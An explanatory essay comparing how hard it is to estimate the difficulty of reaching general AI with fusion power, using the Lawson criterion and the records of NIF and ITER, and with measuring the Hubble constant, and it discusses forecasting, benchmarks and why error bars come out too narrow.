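# How hard is general artificial intelligence? Comparisons with fusion power and cosmological measurement

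## What is being compared, and what makes a scientific problem hard?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all kinds of cognitive work. Definitions differ a good deal, and people disagree about whether such a system already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Earlier that year Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a classic AI textbook, had called AGI "several major breakthroughs away" in an interview excerpted in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*.

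Most of the current argument concerns large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in a passage of text. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that to predict the next word well, a model has to learn grammar and a considerable amount about the world. During training, a computer compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per word-piece of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion word-pieces needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

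Researchers then score the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. One benchmark, MMLU, covers academic subjects from chemistry to law. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that the best language models scored around 90% on tests of this kind by late 2024. Once models score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks reach that point within years of their introduction, and some within months.

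Fusion power would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the reaction that heats the Sun. Existing nuclear plants all use fission, which splits heavy nuclei instead (Fortune, 2025). Joining nuclei is harder because they carry the same electric charge and repel one another. A star overcomes the repulsion with gravity, but engineers on Earth have to use heat. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* puts the temperature they need at 100 to 150 million degrees in a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds the hot gas (the plasma) with magnets. Engineers can reach such temperatures, but they have worked for decades on holding the plasma there for long enough. They do know what they have to achieve, because a formula called the Lawson criterion gives the density, temperature and confinement time that a reactor needs.

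Cosmologists face a problem of measurement. One quantity they want to know is the universe's present rate of expansion, the Hubble constant, which is exactly defined as the extra speed at which galaxies recede for each additional megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years) of distance. A galaxy's speed is fairly easy to read from its light, but its distance is hard to measure. No single method works at every range, so astronomers use a distance ladder, which *A new method to build the (inverse) distance ladder* (2019) describes as a succession of techniques, each of which calibrates the one that reaches further. *LADDER* (2024) describes two versions. The usual ladder starts from geometric measurements of nearby objects and proceeds through certain well-understood stars to exploding stars called type Ia supernovae. The inverse ladder starts from the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow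 of the early universe, and works back towards us. The two should agree, but *Testing the Distance Duality Relation with Cosmological Observations at high Redshift* (2025) puts the discrepancy between their calibrations at more than five standard deviations, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a million tries.

### The comparison in print

According to an old joke, fusion is always twenty or thirty years away, and people who doubt that AGI will come soon now apply the joke to AGI. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to keep receding in the same way, but always five to ten years off. A reader made the same joke in a comment on Marcus (2026), *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, an essay on one laboratory head's shifting dates. *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* (2025), a blog post, makes the comparison at greater length and traces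 both projects to the late 1950s. Both began with hopes of quick success and met unexpected difficulties, and AI went through a first "winter" by 1974 and a second collapse of funding in 1987.

A run of failed forecasts is primarily evidence about the forecasters. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Evans says that leading AI scientists' past mistakes don't show they are wrong now but are a reason to hesitate, which seems about right.

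*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AGI lacks three things fusion has: fully understood physical laws, a blueprint that scientists agree will work, and a worldwide consortium with tens of billions of dollars to build it. (The consortium is ITER, which is building an experimental reactor in France.) For AGI, the post says, there is no agreement on the underlying rules, the general view is that existing blueprints will fail however far anyone scales them, and projects cost tens of millions of dollars at most. It concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably further off. It doesn't consider fusion close either, giving ITER less than even odds of "positive energy" by its 2035 target.

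Most of the replies reject this. One commenter disputes that there is a consensus on tokamaks as a source of useful energy, and adds that funding reflects the opinions of politicians, which are no guide to the technology. Another says that fusion keeps proving harder than experts expect, while AI often proves easier. The author replies that people have been over-optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage. A third argues that controlled fusion requires getting conditions exactly right, whereas AGI, once achieved, would keep itself going, more like a bomb than a reactor. That argument rests on a guess about what AGI would be like, and it concerns what happens after AGI is achieved. The premise about money no longer holds. In the Hindustan Times interview, Russell speaks of trillions of dollars of investment in AI, fifty times the Manhattan Project.

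Almost no published work compares the difficulty of AGI with that of cosmological measurement. Ganguli (2026), in the journal *Daedalus*, comes closest. He contrasts the precise laws that physicists have for space, time and matter with the first beginnings of an understanding of the mind. His contrast is about how much people understand, and he doesn't use it to estimate how far off AGI is. Anyone who wants the cosmological comparison has to build it from the measurement literature, which addresses other questions.

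### Effort, and knowledge of the effort

The LessWrong argument conflates two questions. The first is how much effort a problem takes, measured by the money, researcher time and computation people have used by the time they solve it. The second is how well anyone can estimate that effort in advance.

Understood laws and an agreed blueprint are reasons to trust an estimate of fusion's difficulty, but not to think the difficulty is small. The post's author says in a reply that we understand in detail what a reactor takes, and that it is still at least fifteen years away. AGI lacks such laws and blueprints, which is a reason to distrust estimates of its difficulty, whether they seem too high or too low. The author's inference has some merit, because if no blueprint exists, somebody has to find one, and fusion researchers have largely finished that work. But finding one might take two years or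 sixty, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either figure.

Suppose experts expect one problem to take 30 years, give or take five. They expect another to take between 3 and 300 years, with equal odds for each equal *ratio* of times, so that 3 to 30 years is as likely as 30 to 300. The median is 30 years in both cases, but the second problem has about a one in four chance of being solved within ten years and about a one in four chance of lasting more than a century. Calling it "harder" or "easier" than the first would leave out this uncertainty, which is most of what matters about it.

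The Apollo programme was enormously hard, and its engineers had a good idea of how hard. Powered flight proved easier than Wilbur Wright had expected. He later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in December 1903, with money from their bicycle business.

Estimates of the remaining work can also grow while the work is going well. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* describes this for AI. Each time a system passes a challenge, from image recognition to the bar exam, people learn more about what "human-level" involves, so the goal seems to move away almost as fast as the field approaches it. The essay compares this to self-driving cars, which have a long history of over-optimistic dates. If this account is right, a growing estimate is compatible with real progress, and we can't infer from either how much work actually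 remains.

Even if we know that a project is only modestly difficult, we can't predict when it will be finished, because someone has to want it enough to pay for it. One LessWrong commenter gives the example of the *Breitspurbahn*, a railway with a three-metre gauge that Hitler planned to run between European cities. It needed no dramatic new technology, but nobody built it, while people have since landed on the Moon.

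### Five tests

How well people can judge a problem's difficulty depends on five factors that we can check separately: whether the target is specified, whether a theory lays out what reaching it requires, whether there is a way to measure how far away it is, how fast experiments give feedback, and whether more effort brings more progress. Each is a matter of degree. The first three mostly affect how good an estimate can be, while the last two also affect how much work the problem takes.

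A problem's difficulty is hard to estimate without a clear goal. People who define AGI differently can seem to disagree about how hard it is when they are judging different goals. The blog World of Weird Things compares AGI research to Slavic folk tales in which a villain orders the hero to go he knows not where and fetch he knows not what. It applies the fusion joke to AGI but argues that the comparison is too generous to AGI, because fusion researchers know both what they want and what is stopping them.

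**Theory.** The model case is Apollo, which is Evans's preferred contrast with AGI. Engineers had a theory of gravity and a theory of rockets, and they knew how far away the Moon was. Evans suggests that Isaac Newton, given the specifications of the Saturn rocket, could in principle have worked out whether it would get there. The core of that sum is the rocket equation,

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁),

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains (ignoring gravity and air), vₑ the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass when the fuel has gone. To gain a speed equal to that of its exhaust, a rocket must start at about 2.7 times its empty mass; to gain twice that speed, 7.4 times; three times, 20. An engineer can see from this, before cutting any metal, which designs are hopeless. One LessWrong commenter makes the same point about fusion, where the physical laws rule out many approaches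 in advance.

People can make progress without a theory. Evans allows that AI may be in an empirical stage, as Galileo's observations came before Newton's laws. But without a theory, researchers can't work out how much is left to do.

**Yardstick.** Chess had an excellent yardstick in Elo ratings. The gap D between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score as 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a lead of 200 points means about 0.76 points per game. Programs can play rated opponents too, which puts them on the same scale as people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997.

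The forecast needed both a steady trend and a number to reach, which was Kasparov's rating. Without that number, Russell and Norvig would have known how fast programs were improving but not when they would win. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no such metric for targets as broad as general machine intelligence. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Brockman told an interviewer earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, but it is hard to know what that percentage measures.

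A problem is harder when feedback is slow. A baker who changes the amount of salt knows by evening whether it was a good idea, but an apple breeder who crosses two varieties waits years for the seedling to fruit. The breeder's problem may be no deeper, but a career allows far fewer attempts at it. High costs also limit the number of attempts when each trial needs a new machine. Fast feedback helps only if the trial tests what the researcher wants to know. A breeder could measure a seedling's leaves within weeks and learn little about its apples.

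**Effort.** Problems differ in whether doubling the budget would bring the goal nearer, and by how much. For the semiconductor industry, the answer was unusually clear. Gordon Moore tracked several properties of computer chips in the 1960s, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the number of transistors per chip fit a neat curve. The curve predicted progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote it into a formal roadmap. Firms could then plan their spending around it, which presumably helped to keep it true.

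The corresponding bet in AI is that larger models and more training compute will keep producing more capable systems. Russell says he has never accepted this as a route to real intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World, makes the narrower objection that the regularities behind the bet are empirical observations, like Moore's law, and he thinks they have already begun to fade.

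## How do fusion researchers know how far they have to go?

In 1955 J. D. Lawson, a researcher at Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, calculated the conditions that a useful fusion reactor would need. His report stayed secret until 1957. Since then, physicists have used his calculation to judge how close an experiment has come to producing more energy than it takes in. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) goes through the derivation and compiles published results from many kinds of fusion experiment, so readers can compare machines built fifty years apart.

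### Why the fuel must be hot, dense and confined

The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, they form a helium nucleus and a neutron, which share 17.6 million electronvolts of energy. The neutron carries four fifths of this energy out of the plasma because it has no electric charge, and a power plant would have to catch it in the surrounding walls and use the heat to make steam. Magnets can keep the helium nucleus in the plasma because it is charged, and its fifth of the energy heats the rest of the fuel.

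The fuel must be hot for its nuclei to overcome their repulsion. Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. A hot plasma also loses energy as X-rays, which its electrons give off when they swerve past nuclei. Lawson realised that below a certain temperature the plasma radiates energy faster than the helium nuclei from fusion can replace it. For deuterium and tritium, that temperature is 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees. Making the plasma denser doesn't help, because both rates grow with the square of the density.

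Density matters because nuclei have to collide to fuse. If engineers double it, each nucleus collides twice as often, and there are twice as many nuclei, so the number of reactions per cubic metre quadruples. The heat stored in the plasma only doubles, so fusion takes less time to release as much energy as was used to heat the fuel.

The plasma must keep its heat until that happens. Physicists measure this by the energy confinement time, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. In 2018 the Canadian company General Fusion ran experiments that tried to heat a plasma by crushing the chamber around it with high explosives. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) analyses the best of these experiments. The plasma became almost two hundred times denser, but the temperature of its nuclei rose only from 0.600 to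 0.629 keV. The compression took 139 millionths of a second, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50 millionths, so the heat escaped while the chamber was still closing.

### The Lawson criterion

In a steady plasma, the heating from outside plus the heating from helium nuclei must equal the X-ray losses plus the leakage. Each of these four has a simple expression per cubic metre. Let n be the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature and τ the energy confinement time. Half the nuclei are deuterium and half tritium, so the fusion power is n²RE/4, where E is the energy of one reaction and R, the reactivity, expresses how readily the two kinds of nucleus fuse at temperature T. The helium nuclei return a fraction f of that power to the plasma, about 0.2. The energy gain Q is the fusion power divided by the outside heating, so the outside heating is the fusion power divided by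 Q. The X-ray losses are Cn²√T, where C is a constant, and the leakage is 3nT/τ. Together they give

(f + 1/Q) × n²RE/4 = Cn²√T + 3nT/τ,

and solving for nτ gives

nτ = 3T / [(f + 1/Q) × RE/4 − C√T].

The right-hand side depends only on the temperature and the desired gain, so it is the same whatever the machine's shape and however it holds the plasma. Physicists can therefore calculate the requirement first and then measure how far any experiment falls short.

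Many researchers multiply both sides by T to get a single number, nTτ, called the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that the required value is lowest at a temperature of about 14 keV, or 160 million degrees. For a gain of one, it is 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV s per cubic metre. For ignition, when the helium nuclei supply enough heat for the operators to switch off all external heating, it is 2.9 × 10²¹. The value for ignition is about six times as high because a plasma with a gain of one receives 1.2 units of heating for each unit of fusion energy (one from outside and 0.2 from helium), while an ignited plasma receives only the 0.2 from helium.

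A plasma at 14 keV with a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, roughly 250,000 times thinner than air, needs a confinement time of about a third of a second for a gain of one and about two seconds for ignition. Real plasmas need somewhat longer confinement times because they contain impurities and are cooler towards the edge.

### How the record rose and then stopped

Physicists have measured triple products since the early days of fusion research. These are some of the records that tokamaks have set, from the data that Wurzel and Hsu compiled:

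| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | Factor still missing for ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 |
| 1972 | ST | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 12,000 |
| 1974 | TFR | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2,200 |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 120 |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 5 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 |

The record grew about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 20 months on average. It grew faster early on, by a factor of 1,200 in the nine years to 1978 and by a factor of 33 in the next seventeen. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 figure.

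This is an awkward case for anyone who hopes to forecast by extending a trend to a known target, as Russell and Norvig did for chess. In 1995 fusion researchers had a trend and a target less than a factor of four away. At the average rate since 1969, tokamaks would have reached the target in about three years, and at the slower rate since 1984, in seven or eight. More than thirty years later, they still have not reached it.

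Wurzel and Hsu give cost as the usual explanation for the long plateau. Each further advance needed a much larger machine, and they put the price of the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, at $3.5 billion and that of ITER at more than $25 billion. Researchers also turned to other aims. In 2021 and 2023 the teams at JET, a European tokamak in England, ran long pulses to prepare for ITER and produced record amounts of energy, 59 and then 69 megajoules (MJ), without trying for a record triple product. The plateau shows that researchers can know how far they have to go to within a small factor without knowing when they will get there, but it doesn't show that tokamak physics had reached a limit.

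The triple product can also mislead, because an experiment's progress depends on its temperature as well as on the product of its density and confinement time. TFTR's record triple product in 1995 was well above the 4.6 × 10²⁰ required for a gain of one, yet the gain in that shot was only 0.16. Its nuclei were at 43 keV, about three times the best temperature. Wurzel and Hsu warn that a designer can trade density against confinement time but can't trade either against temperature. JET achieved the highest gain of any tokamak, 0.63, in 1997 with a triple product that was not a record. MagLIF, an American experiment that crushes a metal cylinder around its fuel, has exceeded a triple product of 10²¹, but at only 2.6 keV, which is too cold.

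### The 2022 shot, and three kinds of breakeven

NIF uses lasers instead of magnets. It fires 192 beams into a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel pellet inside, and the rest implodes. The fuel's own inertia holds it together for around a tenth of a billionth of a second, which is enough because the fuel is so dense.

heise's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion* reports that in December 2022 the facility's lasers delivered 2.05 MJ to the target and fusion released 3.15 MJ, 1.54 times as much. This was the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than it took in. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) notes that this had been the project's goal since 2009.

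Whether 1.54 is the right figure depends on what counts as "taking in". Only about 1% of the laser's energy typically ends up in the fuel, so compared with the energy the fuel absorbed, the gain was around 170. Compared with the electricity that drives the lasers, it was far lower. Wurzel and Hsu take 10% as a typical efficiency for turning electricity into laser light. At that efficiency, 2.05 MJ of light costs 20.5 MJ of electricity, and the gain falls to 0.15. (NIF's own lasers are less efficient than that, so the true figure is worse.)

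A power plant would also have to turn its heat back into electricity. If a steam turbine converts 40% of the heat, and e is the efficiency with which the plant turns electricity into heating for the fuel, then

electricity returned / electricity used = 0.4 × e × (Q + 1),

where the 1 is there because the plant recovers the heating energy too. For the 2022 shot with a 10% efficient laser, this comes to about 0.1.

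On 7 April 2025, NIF set a new record. According to LLNL (2026), the annual report of the laboratory that runs the facility, the lasers delivered 2.08 MJ and fusion released 8.6 MJ. On the same assumptions, the two shots compare as follows:

| Ratio | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy / energy absorbed by the fuel | about 170 | about 460 |
| Fusion energy / laser light on the target | 1.54 | 4.13 |
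| Fusion energy / electricity for the lasers | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Electricity returned / electricity used | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Scientific breakeven means a ratio of one in the second row, and NIF has passed it. Wurzel and Hsu would reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, for a ratio of one in the third row. Engineering breakeven means a ratio of one in the last row. By the formula, a machine with a 10% efficient laser would need a scientific gain of 24 to reach it. A magnetic machine, which typically turns about 70% of its electricity into heating, would need 2.6.

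A plant at engineering breakeven would have no electricity left to sell. As a rule of thumb, Wurzel and Hsu suggest that practical fusion power needs a scientific gain of about 100 with lasers or 20 with magnets, which would let a plant sell roughly three or more units of electricity for each unit it used. Even that doesn't guarantee commercial breakeven, the point at which plants can make money. The walls have to survive years of neutron bombardment. The plant has to breed its own tritium, which is scarce in nature because half of it decays every 12.3 years. Someone has to maintain and license the machine, and the neighbours have to accept it. There is no formula for the distance to commercial breakeven, and Wurzel and Hsu treat economics and social acceptance as being as important as energy gain.

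NIF's progress towards scientific breakeven was uneven. Its gain rose from 0.01 in 2013 to only 0.09 in February 2021, then reached 0.69 six months later. The triple product rose only from 1.1 × 10²² in 2014 to 1.6 × 10²² in the August 2021 shot. In that shot, the centre of the fuel became hot enough for its helium nuclei to ignite the colder fuel around it, and after that small improvements had large effects. The record shot of 2025 repeated a target design that had released 5 MJ earlier that year, and LLNL attributes the higher yield to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Someone who judged NIF by its energy output alone would have seen little reason for optimism at the beginning of 2021.

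LLNL has since lowered the limit on NIF's laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ during repairs, because damage to the optics has increased (Brunton 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). The laboratory plans to upgrade the laser to 2.6 MJ and thinks yields above 30 MJ would then be possible. That would be a gain of about 12, half of what engineering breakeven needs. NIF's main purpose is nuclear weapons research, though, and it was not designed as a prototype power plant.

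### Dates for a power plant

In 1976, US fusion planners drew up a programme plan that tied dates to levels of funding. Supporters of fusion still cite it in reply to the joke that fusion is always thirty years away, because the funding never followed the plan. That is partly fair, since a planner who promises a reactor in twenty years for a certain budget hasn't made a mistake if the budget never comes. But the missing funding also means that nobody has tested the planners' dates, so we can't say they would have been right with more money.

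ITER is late even though it has had the money. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, a Russian-language news report from Ukraine, gives the current schedule, which dates from 2024. Operators are to begin research with hydrogen and deuterium in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and burn deuterium and tritium in 2039. That is four years later than the 2016 plan. Part of the delay came from repairs to the steel sectors that will form the vacuum vessel. Workers spent three years correcting the sectors' edges, which have to fit together before welding. Planners could not have predicted these repairs from the Lawson criterion.

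Assembly has gone better recently. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that it was almost six months ahead of schedule in July 2026. In late November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), engineers lowered the seventh of nine modules between two others with less than five centimetres to spare on either side. They expect to install the last two by mid-2027. Six months is a modest gain compared with the four years lost. ITER's most important experiment is still thirteen years away, and ITER won't supply electricity even then.

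Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the private company with the most advanced tokamak, is building a machine called SPARC in Massachusetts. SPARC is designed to reach about the same triple product as ITER, but with a denser plasma confined for less time. Wurzel and Hsu list a projected density of 10²⁰ per cubic metre and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds for ITER. SPARC's stronger magnets should hold a plasma four times as dense, so it needs a confinement time of only 0.77 seconds. The projected triple product of both machines is between 6 × 10²¹ and 8 × 10²¹, although the projects have set more modest goals, a gain of ten for ITER and two for SPARC.

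In January 2026 the company's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, answered the joke by saying that fusion is "actually two years away" and that CFS would switch SPARC on in 2027. Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026), a promotional article, includes his remarks. But the joke is about power plants, and SPARC is a demonstration machine. CFS plans to connect its first plant to the grid in the 2030s. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that SPARC was about 80% complete by the end of July and that the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, had no update on the completion date. The company has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital that fusion companies have raised worldwide.

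Several other companies have published results that can be compared on the same scale. Tokamak Energy reached a triple product of 6.3 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, matching the best tokamaks of the late 1970s. Zap Energy reached 1.2 × 10¹⁸ the same year, about the level of 1974, although that figure rests on an assumed confinement time. TAE Technologies reached 2.3 × 10¹⁷ in 2021, level with the tokamaks of 1972. These results would have to improve by a factor of about 500 to 13,000 to reach ignition. The companies have mostly chosen designs with weaker results so far because they hope such machines will be cheaper to build and run. That may be a good bet, since the early tokamaks improved by a similar factor in a couple of decades, but tokamaks then stalled a factor of four short of ignition.

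Not all fusion forecasts have been too early. In their 2021 paper, Wurzel and Hsu named three machines that might pass scientific breakeven: NIF and SPARC in the 2020s, and ITER by 2040. NIF did so a year after they submitted the paper. They could judge this well because NIF had already reached a gain of about 0.7 and they knew what it needed to reach breakeven. The dates for SPARC and ITER have since slipped.

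### Did NIF achieve ignition?

In July 2020, Mati_Roy (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* The combined estimate from 138 people was March 2024. On 16 December 2022, eleven days after NIF's successful shot, Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

Physicists have used at least three definitions of ignition. In magnetic fusion, a plasma ignites when its helium nuclei heat it faster than it loses energy, so that it needs no outside heating. No tokamak has achieved this. Laser researchers also use the word to mean that the hot centre of a fuel pellet sets off the fuel around it, which NIF achieved in August 2021. In 1997, the US National Academies tried to settle the matter for laser fusion by defining ignition as producing more fusion energy than the laser delivers, which NIF did in December 2022. People still combine these definitions.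 For example, Power Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*, published in 2026, describes ignition as a self-sustaining reaction that also produces more energy than it needs.

Everyone in this dispute accepts the figures of 2.05 and 3.15 MJ. The forecasters had used one word for several targets, and they could fix the problem by naming the quantity they meant, as a later Metaculus question does. In 2025 its forecasters expected a scientific gain of five in July 2037 and a wall-plug gain (which counts the electricity used) of one in October 2043. Another group's median prediction for when fusion will supply at least 0.1% of the world's primary energy was July 2051, about twenty-six years away.

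## Why do cosmological measurements go wrong when the quantity is well defined?

Cosmologists agree on what they are measuring, unlike the forecasters who argued about ignition. If the Hubble constant is 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away recedes at about 7,000 kilometres per second. Yet for much of the past century astronomers have published values for the constant that differ by far more than their stated errors allow.

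### Two routes to one number

Geometric methods measure distance most directly, but they only work for nearby objects. *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) puts their limit at about 10 megaparsecs, and usually at less than 0.1 megaparsecs. To measure the expansion rate, astronomers need distances beyond 100 megaparsecs, because galaxies also move at a few hundred kilometres per second under one another's gravity. At 10 megaparsecs, expansion contributes only about 700 kilometres per second to a galaxy's velocity, so an additional motion of 300 kilometres per second would put the measured rate off by about 40%, compared with 4% at 100 megaparsecs.

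A team called SH0ES covers the gap in three steps. It starts with objects whose distances astronomers can work out by geometry. For nearby stars they use parallax, the small shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. These distances give the true brightness of Cepheids, pulsating stars that are brighter the more slowly they pulse. Next, the team finds Cepheids in galaxies where a type Ia supernova has also exploded. The Cepheids give the distance to the galaxy, and the distance gives the true brightness of the supernova. Finally, the team observes type Ia supernovae much farther away, works out their distances from how faint they look, and compares those distances with the speeds at which the expansion of the universe carries them away.

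Each brightness becomes a distance through the inverse-square law,

d = √(L / 4πF),

where L is the light an object gives off and F is the light that arrives per square metre. If Cepheids are really 10% brighter than astronomers think, every distance that depends on them comes out about 5% too short, and the Hubble constant about 5% too high.

The other route starts from the cosmic microwave background. For roughly its first 380,000 years the universe was a hot plasma with sound waves travelling through it. When the plasma cooled enough for atoms to form, its light escaped, carrying a pattern of slightly warmer and cooler patches that the waves had made. From the strength of this pattern at different sizes, cosmologists work out how much ordinary and dark matter the universe contained, and from that how far the sound had travelled. That length spans about 0.6 degrees on the sky, so they can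 calculate how far away the pattern is, much as you can judge how far off a person is if you know their height. They then find the present rate of expansion that would put the pattern at that distance.

That last step relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe contains ordinary matter, cold dark matter and a constant dark energy. If the model leaves something out, the answer can be wrong even if every measurement is right.

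### The values since Hubble

Edwin Hubble's first values for the expansion rate of the universe were more than five times the one accepted today (Croft and Dailey, 2011, *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*). If galaxies had always moved apart at the speeds those values imply, they would all have been in one place less than three billion years ago, but some rocks on Earth are older than that. In 1952, Walter Baade showed that part of the error came from treating two kinds of pulsating star as one. The Cepheids seen in other galaxies were intrinsically about four times as bright as astronomers had assumed, so those galaxies were about twice as far away.

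Later, for about twenty years, astronomers measuring the Hubble constant were divided into two camps. Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann found values near 50, and Gérard de Vaucouleurs found values near 100. The two camps' error bars mostly didn't overlap, and most of them also excluded 70, which is roughly the value accepted today.

The Hubble Space Telescope's Key Project, which published its final results in 2001, observed Cepheids in more distant galaxies and used them to calibrate several longer-range methods. It achieved its target error of about 10%. Two years later, the first results from WMAP, a satellite that mapped the microwave background, gave almost the same number. Croft and Dailey think the agreement convinced most researchers that they had reached their goal.

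| Year | Measurement | Hubble constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Key Project (distance ladder) | 72 ± 8 |
| 2003 | WMAP (microwave background) | 72 ± 5 |
| 2025 | Local Distance Network (many local methods) | 73.50 ± 0.81 |
| 2025 | Planck, SPT and ACT (microwave background) | 67.24 ± 0.35 |
| 2025 | DESI (galaxy clustering, with nuclear reactions in the early universe) | 68.51 ± 0.58 |

The agreement of 2003 was less impressive than it looked. With errors of 8 and 5, the two methods could have differed by 6 without anyone worrying. They do now differ by about 6, and the errors have shrunk. To express the gap in standard errors, divide the difference by the combined error:

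(73.50 − 67.24) / √(0.81² + 0.35²) = 6.26 / 0.88 = 7.1.

Particle physicists, who have seen many apparent discoveries evaporate, usually ask for five before they claim one.

The local value in this sum comes from an attempt to settle the matter. About forty specialists, including members of competing groups, met in Bern in March 2025. They voted on which methods to trust most before anyone calculated a result, and planned to publish whatever value came out. Casertano and colleagues then tried leaving methods out. Removing either the Cepheids or the main alternative to them, a type of red giant star, hardly changed the answer. Replacing the supernovae with methods based on whole galaxies changed it by less than 0.1 but doubled the error.

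A single mistake seems unlikely to account for all this. To bring the local value down to 67.24, type Ia supernovae would have to be about a fifth brighter than astronomers think, and the galaxy methods would need a matching error. Nearly all the local methods share the same few geometric distances, but those distances come from three different techniques. The DESI estimate doesn't use the pattern in the microwave background and still falls 5.0 standard errors below the local value, though it does assume the standard model. Casertano and colleagues think that several independent errors are an increasingly unlikely explanation and that the gap may point to new physics.

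The disagreement was still unresolved in 2026. SciTechDaily's *The Universe Is Expanding Too Fast and Scientists Can’t Explain Why* (2026), a reposted press release, says the new local value has intensified the problem. According to *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026), a review, a credible 1% measurement would require knowing the brightness scale of Cepheids and similar stars to about 0.5%, with several kinds of star in agreement, and that of supernovae to about 0.7%. Together these give an error of √(0.5² + 0.7²), or about 0.9%, before some smaller contributions.

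### Why error bars come out too narrow

Baade's discovery corrected a systematic error, which shifts every measurement in the same direction. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) gives the example of a measuring instrument that has expanded in the heat. Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, because they fall on both sides of the true value, but it does not remove a systematic error.

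Suppose that each supernova gives a distance with a random error of 7%, and that a calibration fault makes all the distances 3% too short. Averaging 100 supernovae reduces the random error to 0.7%, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.07%, but the 3% error remains. If the astronomers don't know about the fault, they will publish an error of 0.7% and later 0.07%, growing much more confident as they add data. The true value will be about 4 of their standard errors from the first result and about 43 from the second.

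Researchers can correct for the systematic errors they know about and add an allowance for those they suspect, but they can do neither for errors they haven't thought of. Shlyakhter points out that researchers discover these gradually, as independent groups compare results, so any published error bar is likely to omit some. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, observed that laboratories often based their error estimates on their own observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating a measurement on the same equipment shows how steady the equipment is, but it doesn't reveal a fault that affects every reading.

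*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light with later, more precise results. One of its measures was a "surprise index", the share of later results that lie more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the earlier value. If later results scattered around the earlier values as the stated error bars implied, this share would be 2%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that it was between about 10% and 40%.

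Untrained people do about as badly. In laboratory studies, psychologists have asked people for ranges for quantities that can be looked up, such as the distance between two places. CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft US government report, puts the surprise index in those studies between 5% and 50%. It also reports that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended speed of light didn't include today's value. We shouldn't count that as 25 separate failures, since each recommendation drew on much of the same evidence as the one before, but the recommendations were supposed to allow for every source of error.

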